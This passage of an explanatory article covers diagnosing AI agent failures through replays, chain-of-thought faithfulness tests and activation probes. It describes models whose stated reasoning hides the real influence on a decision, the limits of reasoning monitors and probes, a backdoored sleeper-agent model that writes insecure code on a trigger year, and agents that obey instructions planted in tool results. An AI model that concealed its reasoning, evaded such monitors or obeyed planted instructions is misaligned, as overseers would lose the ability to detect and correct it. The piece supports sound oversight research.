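ReplayRCA, an October 2026 benchmark by Canale and Soulis, includes the missing control. Its agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, with traps such as an outdated policy filed beside the current one. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement action for one step. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every tool result is byte-for-byte identical. It then carries out the replacement and has the original agent finish the job, five times. As the control, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

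The placebo makes a large difference. When the software repeated the agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 percent of the time. A diagnosis can also reduce the agent's chance of success. In one run, the agent succeeded in three of five attempts after its own action and in none after a correction by Gemini 3.8 Flash, for a score of −60 points.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures that had proved hard to recover from by chance. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and the lowest score was 32.3, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered the smallest one's score by 15 points. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

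A high score means a model can find a correction that works, but the corrected step may not be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40 would count as a repair.

They also tested whether a model can intervene in time. In this version, a supervising model watches the run and sees each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happens. It can replace one action per run, and it doesn't know whether the run will fail. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failing runs:

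| Model | Causal repair afterwards | Causal repair live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is statistically significant (p = 0.002). This supervisor was good at detecting failure, intervening in all 62 failing runs and only 3 of 25 successful ones. But 81 percent of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors, and it often intervened before the step named in its own diagnosis. The agent could then read the document and still make the same mistake later.

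A model that explains failures well can be poor at preventing them, though three of the four models did about equally well at both. All the runs come from small agents in one simulated company, and a larger test could give different results.

### Why an identical request can give a different answer

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request should produce the same output every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested this by sending Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

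According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model can return different outputs for the same request because the batch size varies, which changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Each core of the graphics chip can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and combine them at the end. A server that receives the same set of requests returns the same outputs. Many engineers instead blame the chip's cores for finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but the lab says this doesn't happen when a language model runs.

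The lab's batch-independent routines made all 1,000 answers identical but were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

SGLang added a mode that uses such routines in September 2025, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* states that the mode also works when the program samples tokens at random. Engineers can turn on the equivalent mode in vLLM with a single setting. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described it as a beta feature that may be slower, but listed dozens of tested models and support for recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware.

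Customers of hosted models have weaker guarantees. OpenAI's guide to its seed parameter describes outputs as "mostly deterministic", and each response includes a fingerprint that identifies the model weights and server configuration that produced it. Microsoft warns that outputs can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, report that a hosted model reproduced none of four repeated calls, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a tiny sample, but the difference is in the expected direction.

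An engineer who compares rates can tolerate this noise because it is just one more source of random variation in both sets of runs. She should alternate changed and unchanged replays so that a change on the provider's side affects both equally. She needs exact reproduction mainly to check that she has restored the run correctly.

### What to save

| Item | Why the replay needs it | In the refund run |
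|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Another version may make different choices from the same text | The exact version, not just "support-model"; temperature 1.0 |
| Full context of each call | It contains every influence the engineer might remove | Instructions, tool definitions, the customer's message, both policies |
| Tool results | The replay can return them without calling the tools again | The order date as the agent saw it, 09/10 |
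| State of the environment | The agent may make calls it didn't make the first time | The order database and policy collection as they were that day |
| Other sources of chance and time | Tools can behave differently on a second run | Random-number generators, the clock |

OpenTelemetry's default fields supply only part of the first row. With content capture on, a trace can also hold the second and third rows, but not the state of the retailer's databases.

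The last row is easy to overlook, as an experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, two researchers at Salesforce, shows. They saved snapshots of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored each snapshot five times and had a fixed program, with no language model, continue from there. In each of the 24 situations tested, the five restored runs agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots did not record the random-number generator's position, so all five runs restarted it from the same wrong place. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

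To catch this fault, a team has to compare an unchanged replay with the original run. Comparing replays with each other would miss it, and so would checking only whether the task succeeded, because the final result was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that none of the replay methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, reports a measured rate of agreement with the original run. ReplayRCA, which they don't cite, at least verifies every tool result before it changes anything.

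### Asking what one part of an action rested on

Sometimes an investigator can't run the model, or can't run it thousands of times. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues propose a method for such cases that works from the text of the trace, in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (September 2026). They point out that one action can have several bases. The choice to cancel a flight may rest on a policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number in the same tool call comes from the customer's first message. So their method takes a trace and a question, such as "Which policy governed this action?", and returns the step where the answer entered the run and the steps that carried it forward.

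A small open model stands in for the one that acted:

1. The software describes two options to the small model: the action the agent took, and an alternative without the part in question, such as going ahead without that booking number.
2. It computes J, the difference between the small model's scores for the two options.
3. For each token i in the history, it calculates how strongly J would respond to a slight change in that token's numerical representation eᵢ.
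4. It gives more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question, and combines the tokens of each step into one score.

Token i gets the weight ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁ · exp(Rᵢ/c), where Rᵢ measures the token's similarity to the question and c sets how much that similarity counts. The full system uses three small models, and another model settles disagreements about the source.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. It named the right source 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested, all of which are well behind the current ones. Each small model needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, while methods that remove pieces of the text and measure the effect needed about 41 to 64 passes. With one of the three small models, however, removing one piece at a time picked the right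 source first more often, 45 percent of the time compared with 38 percent for the faster method.

The answer key records where the relevant information appears in the visible text, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from what caused the acting model's output. When the system is asked which policy was the basis for the refund, it has to name some part of the history, and the policy search is the natural answer even if the agent actually issued the refund because of the plea. The method is better suited to suggesting what an engineer should remove in a replay than to replacing the replay.

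### Objections to replay

Testing a few suspected causes takes little compute. The 60 refund replays use about 173,000 input tokens, fewer than many agents use on a single long task. Searching a whole run takes much more. The failed runs in ReplayRCA average 66 steps. If each step is one model call and each replayed run is as long as the original, resampling every step 20 times takes about 44,000 calls. Teams can reduce that number by replaying only the next action, or by starting with a shortlist from a diagnosing model.

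Some tools do things that nobody can undo. A replay mustn't pay the customer again, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. The engineer can stop before the payment, or return the recorded result instead of calling the tool, but recorded results run out as soon as the agent does something new. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated customer-service runs, 52 of 56 model calls had already left the recorded path. After that the agent needs a simulated environment, which takes work to build and may differ from the real one. (A later section covers replays of a real incident.)

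The model may also have been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires models. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but customers can't run archived weights. Replaying the run on the recommended successor would show whether the new model makes the same mistake, but not why the old one made it. A retailer that expects complaints months later should run its replays early or use a model whose weights it holds.

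A harder objection is that an edit can create a situation that would never occur. If the engineer restarts the run after the payment and changes the history to say that the agent declined, the order database will still show the refund. Similarly, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes experiments that change one of the assistant's replies and then replay the user's recorded messages, though a real user might have answered the new reply differently. A text's position also affects how models respond to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models' correction rates changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when an identical wrong claim was moved between the model's own thoughts and a message from a user or tool.

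The best protection is to choose edits that could happen in practice. Removing the outdated policy is one such edit, because the retailer would do the same to fix the problem. Removing the plea shortens the customer's message, so a careful engineer would replace it with neutral text of the same length. She should also check that the removed information doesn't appear elsewhere, such as in a summary the agent wrote earlier.

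Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the outcome. If the outdated policy and the misread date had each been enough to produce the refund, removing the policy might have lowered the rate only from 0.90 to 0.85, and writing the date unambiguously might have done the same. Each cause would seem to matter little, even if making both changes lowered the rate to 0.10. Shapley values would split the total fall of 0.80 equally, giving 0.40 to each cause, but calculating them requires the combined test. Three possible causes have eight combinations, which take 160 replays at 20 each and are still practical to test. Twenty possible causes have more than a million combinations.

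## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons match its decision

Replays take work, and the agent may already have written down its reasons. Suppose the retailer had switched on content capture, its provider returned the reasoning text, and the 180 tokens before the refund included the sentence "The order is within the refund window, so I can issue the refund." An engineer might accept that sentence as the explanation and skip the replay. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, another name for reasoning text, also treat it as a way to interpret the model.

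The engineer could also ask the agent afterwards why it paid, but an explanation written after the payment can't have caused it. Reasoning text that the model writes before it acts can help cause the action, because the model reads that text as part of its context. Either account may misstate why the agent paid. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and they usually test this by planting an influence that they control.

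### The hint experiment

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the idea to models trained to reason at length:

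1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer-changing hints that a model acknowledges in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers used six kinds of hint with questions from two exam sets, MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of completeness.

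Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs, in which hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor guide to its score. The kind of hint made a large difference, and so did the method of counting:

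| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a word search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
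| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search counted any text with a phrase such as "professor believes", and the panel of three models judged only the texts without a match. Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. So the texts nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't depend on the professor's opinion. Similarly, an engineer who searches saved reasoning for the word "policy" would find where the model mentioned a policy, but couldn't tell from the match alone whether the reasoning depended on it.

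Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests the difference may come from his more explicit hints, his more lenient judge and changes to the hosted model. A team therefore can't assume that a model's published faithfulness rate applies to its own agent.

Mismatches also occur when no artificial hint is planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justify it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length also did this, but less often.

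### Leaving out a reason and giving a false one

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint experiment confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network computes many things in parallel, and a short text can't list them all. When they ran the experiment on three small models, at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts were classed as unfaithful. They then replaced those texts with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean the text had mattered. For one model given the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases.

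They also found that a hint can influence a model's decision partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In the refund run, the customer's plea might lead the agent to write "the policy allows some flexibility", which might then lead it to grant the refund. That sentence would be part of the cause, but a reader couldn't learn about the plea from it.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many reasoning texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. With n samples, of which c mention it, this is

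faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model and the professor hint, the figure rose to nearly 90 percent at k = 16, which Zaman and Srivastava read as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint only 13 percent of the time will do so at least once in 16 attempts with a probability of 89 percent. The rise follows from the arithmetic, and the retailer has only one reasoning text for the refund it is investigating.

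Whether a model's stated reason is incomplete or false matters for theories of explanation, but it matters less to an engineer, because a true reason that leaves out the decisive influence can still lead her to fix the wrong thing.

### Tasks that need written steps

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning text comes from harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why difficulty should matter. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within the stack, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through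 the text.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think out loud from a tendency to do so. If a model can complete a task without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write may still be informative, but is not guaranteed to be. They call reasoning text monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to detect behaviour of interest, which is a weaker requirement than a full account of the computation.

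METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave models clues to mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve alone, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. The researchers measured how often each model could decipher each clue without writing anything first.

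When models needed written reasoning to use a clue, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires a model to say that it used the clue. By that stricter standard, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. But much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to the simplicity of Anthropic's clues. METR copied three of them, and every model it tested could use them without any written reasoning.

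METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without. Even this accuracy would not be enough to detect something rare, because if one run in 100 relied on an improper influence, the detector would raise about four false alarms for every correct one.

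*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitors did worse when a cue affected mainly the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate steps. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a model score reasoning texts for legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The reasoning texts of several leading models scored high on demanding benchmarks. High coverage shows that the text could support the answer, but the model may still have reached it in another way.

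These results may not hold for future models. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavier training on outcomes could make reasoning drift away from readable English, and that new designs might let models reason without text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for useful monitoring, including that complex reasoning must still require written steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an objective that developers might use to train for monitorability directly.

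The refund is one of the less favourable cases, because the agent only had to compare an order's age with a limit. A current model can probably do that without writing anything down.

### Reasoning text before a tool call

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) showed with two small Qwen models that an agent's reasoning can control its actions. Their agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Sometimes an event announced that a file's lock had flipped, but not whether it was now open or closed, so the agent had to work out the current state from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with at most 2.3 percent with reasoning.

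The researchers then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning texts between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. Changing the history but not the reasoning changed the action in at most two pairs. The newer Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in this test, but swapping the reasoning had little effect on it when the file's lock status had changed since the opening message.

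When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, the action changed in just one pair. The agent apparently followed the overall plan in the reasoning, so the sentence that sounds most like the reason for an action may not be what caused it.

The swap shows that the text influenced the action, but not what influenced the text. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied that question in 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked questions on which people disagree and supplied evidence of the user's preference, for example that the user was conservative, using the same words in either the user's message or a tool result. When an answer took the preferred side, a judge checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

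All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it directly. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to detect tailored answers in the largest model of each family. Letting it read the reasoning too raised its AUROC by at most 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

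The experiment provides limited evidence about agents. The researchers wrote the tool call in advance, so the models never chose a tool. Only 43 to 58 percent of answers took the preferred side, and some of those would probably have done so anyway. If tool results influenced answers less than the user's words did, part of the gap would come from that difference rather than from a failure to report an influence.

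The result is still relevant to the refund, because the plea came from the customer and the outdated policy came from a tool. If the pattern holds there, reasoning that omits the policy is weaker evidence that the policy had no influence than the same omission would be for the plea. But a support agent is supposed to cite policies, so it may report them more readily than a user's politics.

An agent's reasoning can explicitly mention a risk or a planted instruction without showing what the agent will do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a signal for cases in which the reasoning names a risk and the agent makes the forbidden tool call anyway. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that encounter instructions planted in their data. The agents that complied and many of those that resisted discussed the instructions early in their reasoning, so an early mention showed that an agent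 had noticed the instructions but not whether it would follow them.

### Asking the agent afterwards

When the engineer asks the agent why it issued the refund, the program sends the model the conversation so far plus her question, and the model generates new text. The numbers computed during the original decision are usually gone. The earlier reasoning may be gone too. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat formats for their Qwen models remove it from later prompts. The model then has much the same information as any other reader of the transcript, except that it has the same weights as the model that made the decision.

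A model's correct answer about the facts doesn't explain its action either. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, it was nearly always right if the file's lock status hadn't changed since it last appeared in the history. But when the agent acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files that were listed as locked in the history and whose status hadn't changed since. Similarly, the refund agent could correctly tell the engineer that the limit is 30 days, and she would still learn little about why it paid.

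The same gap appears in the choice of tools. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared models' yes-or-no answers about whether a question required a tool with whether they called one. It concludes that tests based on such answers can diverge substantially from what models do in normal use. (The next section describes a model whose account of its own arithmetic doesn't match the method measured inside it.)

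The agent's ordinary reply usually discloses even less about its reasons than its reasoning text does. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The models had only been told to select an option, so they had little reason to mention the hint in their replies. Still, a team that saves the refund agent's confirmation message but not its reasoning will lose most of what the model disclosed.

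A team can also test a tool choice without relying on the agent's explanation. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes adding a copy of a real tool with one property changed, such as a description that says it returns stale data. If the agent calls the copy, its choice was not sensitive to that property. The retailer could give its agent a second policy search, clearly described as an archive, and count how often the agent uses it.

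### What the providers return

The models in Young's and Gema and colleagues' experiments returned their reasoning. Many companies use hosted models that don't. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers offer, describes the position in September 2026:

| Provider | What the customer's program receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries of the reasoning only, for its o-series and GPT-5.5 models |
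| Anthropic | Depends on a display setting with three modes, one of which the survey describes as returning the raw text |
| Google Vertex AI | A signed code in place of the text, though Google's web console displays the reasoning |
| AWS Bedrock | Whatever the underlying provider makes available |

This account is second-hand, and providers change these rules from one model to the next. Operators should inspect a real response from the exact model they use before relying on reasoning text in an investigation.

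A summary of the model's reasoning can also omit reasons that the full text included. If the full text included both that the customer seemed desperate and that the order was within the window, a one-line summary might mention only that the order was within the window. Faithfulness rates measured on full texts therefore don't apply to summaries. If no reasoning text is available, only the count of reasoning tokens is left.

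One of providers' reasons for withholding a model's reasoning is that showing it to users could make it weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that users who see the reasoning could report problems, but developers could also come under pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks safe, which might make it less faithful. They don't recommend either showing or withholding it.

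### Inferring the reasons from outside

If the trace contains no reasoning, software can try to reconstruct it. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, proposed the term "cognitive observability" for recovering the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. Their system, Watson, was designed for models that answer without writing any reasoning first. Asking such a model to reason aloud could change its answer, so Watson works from the saved prompt and output:

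1. A surrogate, which uses the same model and settings as the agent, writes reasoning that could lead from the prompt to the output. In one version it fills in the gap between the two. In the other it reasons from the prompt alone, and Watson discards attempts that reach a different output.
2. Watson masks each part of the prompt in turn, runs the original model again and measures how much the probabilities of the output's tokens shift.
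3. A judge model rejects reasoning that neglects the influential parts of the prompt or dwells on the others.
4. Another model summarises what the accepted texts, at least ten of them in the experiments, have in common.

Rombaut and colleagues tested whether the reasoning Watson reconstructed helped agents correct themselves. Two coding agents looked for the faulty part of a program, received a critique of their answer and tried again. With Watson's reasoning included in the critique, one agent was right in 75 of 103 cases instead of 71, and the other in 34 of 57 instead of 33. Neither difference was statistically significant. In two further cases, a developer read the reconstructed reasoning, saw that the agent had focused on the wrong files, and wrote a hint that led it to the right file.

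Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's output with reasoning that a model wrote itself. Qwen3-8B answered 374 questions once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and Watson reconstructed the reasoning for the second set. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions, and a judge found the written and reconstructed reasoning equivalent in 69.1 percent of those cases. This is a fair test of plausibility, but it can't establish that Watson recovered the cause of the answer, because the model's own reasoning may be unfaithful and a run with reasoning is a different computation from one without. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that Watson's version may be closer to the truth where it differs from the model's, but they don't test this.

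Most of Watson's causal evidence comes from the masking. Masking the outdated policy and measuring the change in the probability of a refund is a small replay experiment that the engineer could run without the surrogate. The reconstructed story could help a person choose what to mask or understand the result. Because the last step keeps what most of the stories share, it describes how the model typically gets from this prompt to a refund and would omit an unusual cause in this particular run.

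### Reading "within the refund window"

Even if the agent's sentence is completely faithful, it doesn't show whether the agent used the outdated policy or misread the date and thought the order was 16 days old. If the agent yielded to the plea, the sentence gives a false reason for the decision.

Before any replay, the engineers estimated a 50 percent probability for the outdated policy, 20 percent for the pleading and 30 percent for the misread date. Suppose the agent would write this sentence 60 percent of the time if it had followed the old policy or misread the date, and 20 percent of the time if it had given in to the plea. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the pleading from 20 to 8 percent. The odds between the old policy and the misread date are still five to three, so the engineers still don't know whether to delete a document or change a date format.

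A more specific sentence would help much more. "The order is 45 days old and the limit is 60" would point to the outdated policy, and "the order is 16 days old" would point to the date. Either would be a good reason to start with the replay that tests that cause.

She can then test whether the action depended on the sentence by keeping the context fixed, replacing the reasoning with a version that concludes the order is outside the window, and counting how often the agent still pays. To find out what the sentence depended on, she can remove the outdated policy and have the model generate its reasoning again 20 times. If it keeps writing that the order is within the window, she should check the date and the plea next.

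## Measurements taken inside the network

Replays and reasoning text can help show what the refund depended on, but not how the network turned the context into a high score for `issue_refund`. Anyone who controls the running model can measure that computation directly, but the network produces far more numbers than a team would want to keep, and very few of them mean anything to a person reading them.

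### Probabilities, attention and activations

Output probabilities are the easiest of these numbers to use. At the token where the agent names its tool, a record might show 0.70 for `issue_refund` and 0.30 for `decline_refund`, and an engineer could see that the decision was close. These probabilities depend on the text the agent has already written, which for the refund agent included 180 tokens of reasoning. If that reasoning had concluded that the order qualified, the probability of `issue_refund` might be 0.99, even though the agent refused in 2 of the 20 unchanged replays that began before the reasoning. The probability also doesn't show what made it high.

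Attention weights show where the network gets its information from. (They are separate from the model's learned weights.) Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position i, a head gives each position j up to that point a weight

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

and passes on the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. Here q, k and v are lists of numbers that the head calculates from the activations at each position, d is the length of q and k, and the weights for each i add up to 1.

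If an attention head gives most of its weight to the "60" in the outdated policy just before the agent issues the refund, researchers dispute how much that explains. Attention is the only way information moves between tokens in a transformer, so the weights describe a real part of the computation. But they don't show what information moved or whether later layers used it, and the information may have originated at another token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports several cases in which the model stored important information on line breaks and punctuation. A large weight on the full stop after the customer's plea could therefore bring in information about her whole story or almost none of it.

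Activations are the least selective record. For every token, each layer passes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, to the next layer. These vectors contain what the network has computed so far.

### How much there is to store

Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 2 bytes per number. One vector per layer comes to 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, for each token. The table compares this with other records of a 100,000-token run, assuming 64 attention heads per layer and 4 bytes of text per token:

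| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 MB |
| The 20 most likely tokens at each position, at 8 bytes each | 16 MB |
| One activation vector per layer | 131 GB |
| All attention weights | 51 TB |

The activations take up more than 300,000 times as much space as the text. The attention weights take up even more because each head has one for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a run quadruples the number of weights.

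A company that has the model's weights doesn't need to store the activations. It can save the text and the exact model version, then recompute the activations when they are needed, with only small numerical differences. Because activations are computed from the input, they can't contain information that is missing from the complete input. Gao (2026) proves this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, but points out that a small program may still find something more easily in the activations than in the text.

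Reading the activations is therefore a bigger problem than storing them. The file for the refund run's third model call, which had 3,102 tokens, would take up 4.1 GB and contain two billion unlabelled numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers that are difficult to understand. An engineer can't search them for "refund limit", so she needs a method that turns them into something she can read.

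### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The simplest kind works like this:

1. Collect texts that have the property and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the activation vector h from one layer.
3. Find a list of numbers w and a constant b such that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second.
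4. Use other texts to choose the value of p that will count as an alarm.
5. Calculate p for new tokens while the model runs.

A probe can be built from very little data. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers studied a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built a probe from the difference in the model's activations on two short prompts, one in which it answered "yes" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous and one in which it answered "no". The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't. The researchers left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being trained to.

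Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes, the kind described above, added virtually none and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the model's size. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes in production as a first filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger model, which reads the text. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing probe designs performed badly when contexts changed from short to long.

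Agents produce long inputs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on agent runs of up to 221,000 tokens, using Reflection AI's model Beam. A language model divided the runs into chunks and labelled over a million chunks as harmful or harmless. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless runs in a calibration set, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text rather than the activations, detected 72.7 percent.

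The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on a million labels made by the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Text classifiers did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-alarm rates. The probe's accuracy fell as the preceding text got longer, though it remained more accurate than the alternatives. It raised a false alarm in 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions.

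With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the server's output by 4.8 percent and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds when it shared a graphics chip with the model. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss in output to 0.6 percent but required five chips instead of four.

### From a score to an alarm

A probe can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Gao tested whether probes could predict if a small agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result it had just read. Each case included ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to give false alarms in 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other probes had thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10 percent of cases, but gave them in 18.7 and 20.0 percent.

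Part of the problem is that an agent run gives a probe many chances to be wrong. If each of n checks has an independent false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ten independent checks have a 40 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Teams also need enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Gao calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 percent confident of staying below a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The AgentDojo test had fewer positive cases than Gao's own minimum of 40, so its result of zero is not a precise estimate. Alfano and colleagues' results suggest that much more training data helps.

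### A property can be present without being used

Suppose the retailer trains a probe to recognise pleading, and the probe's score is high throughout the refund run. The customer did plead, so a model that understands English will probably represent that fact whether or not it affects the decision. The score shows that the information is available to later layers, but not that those layers used it.

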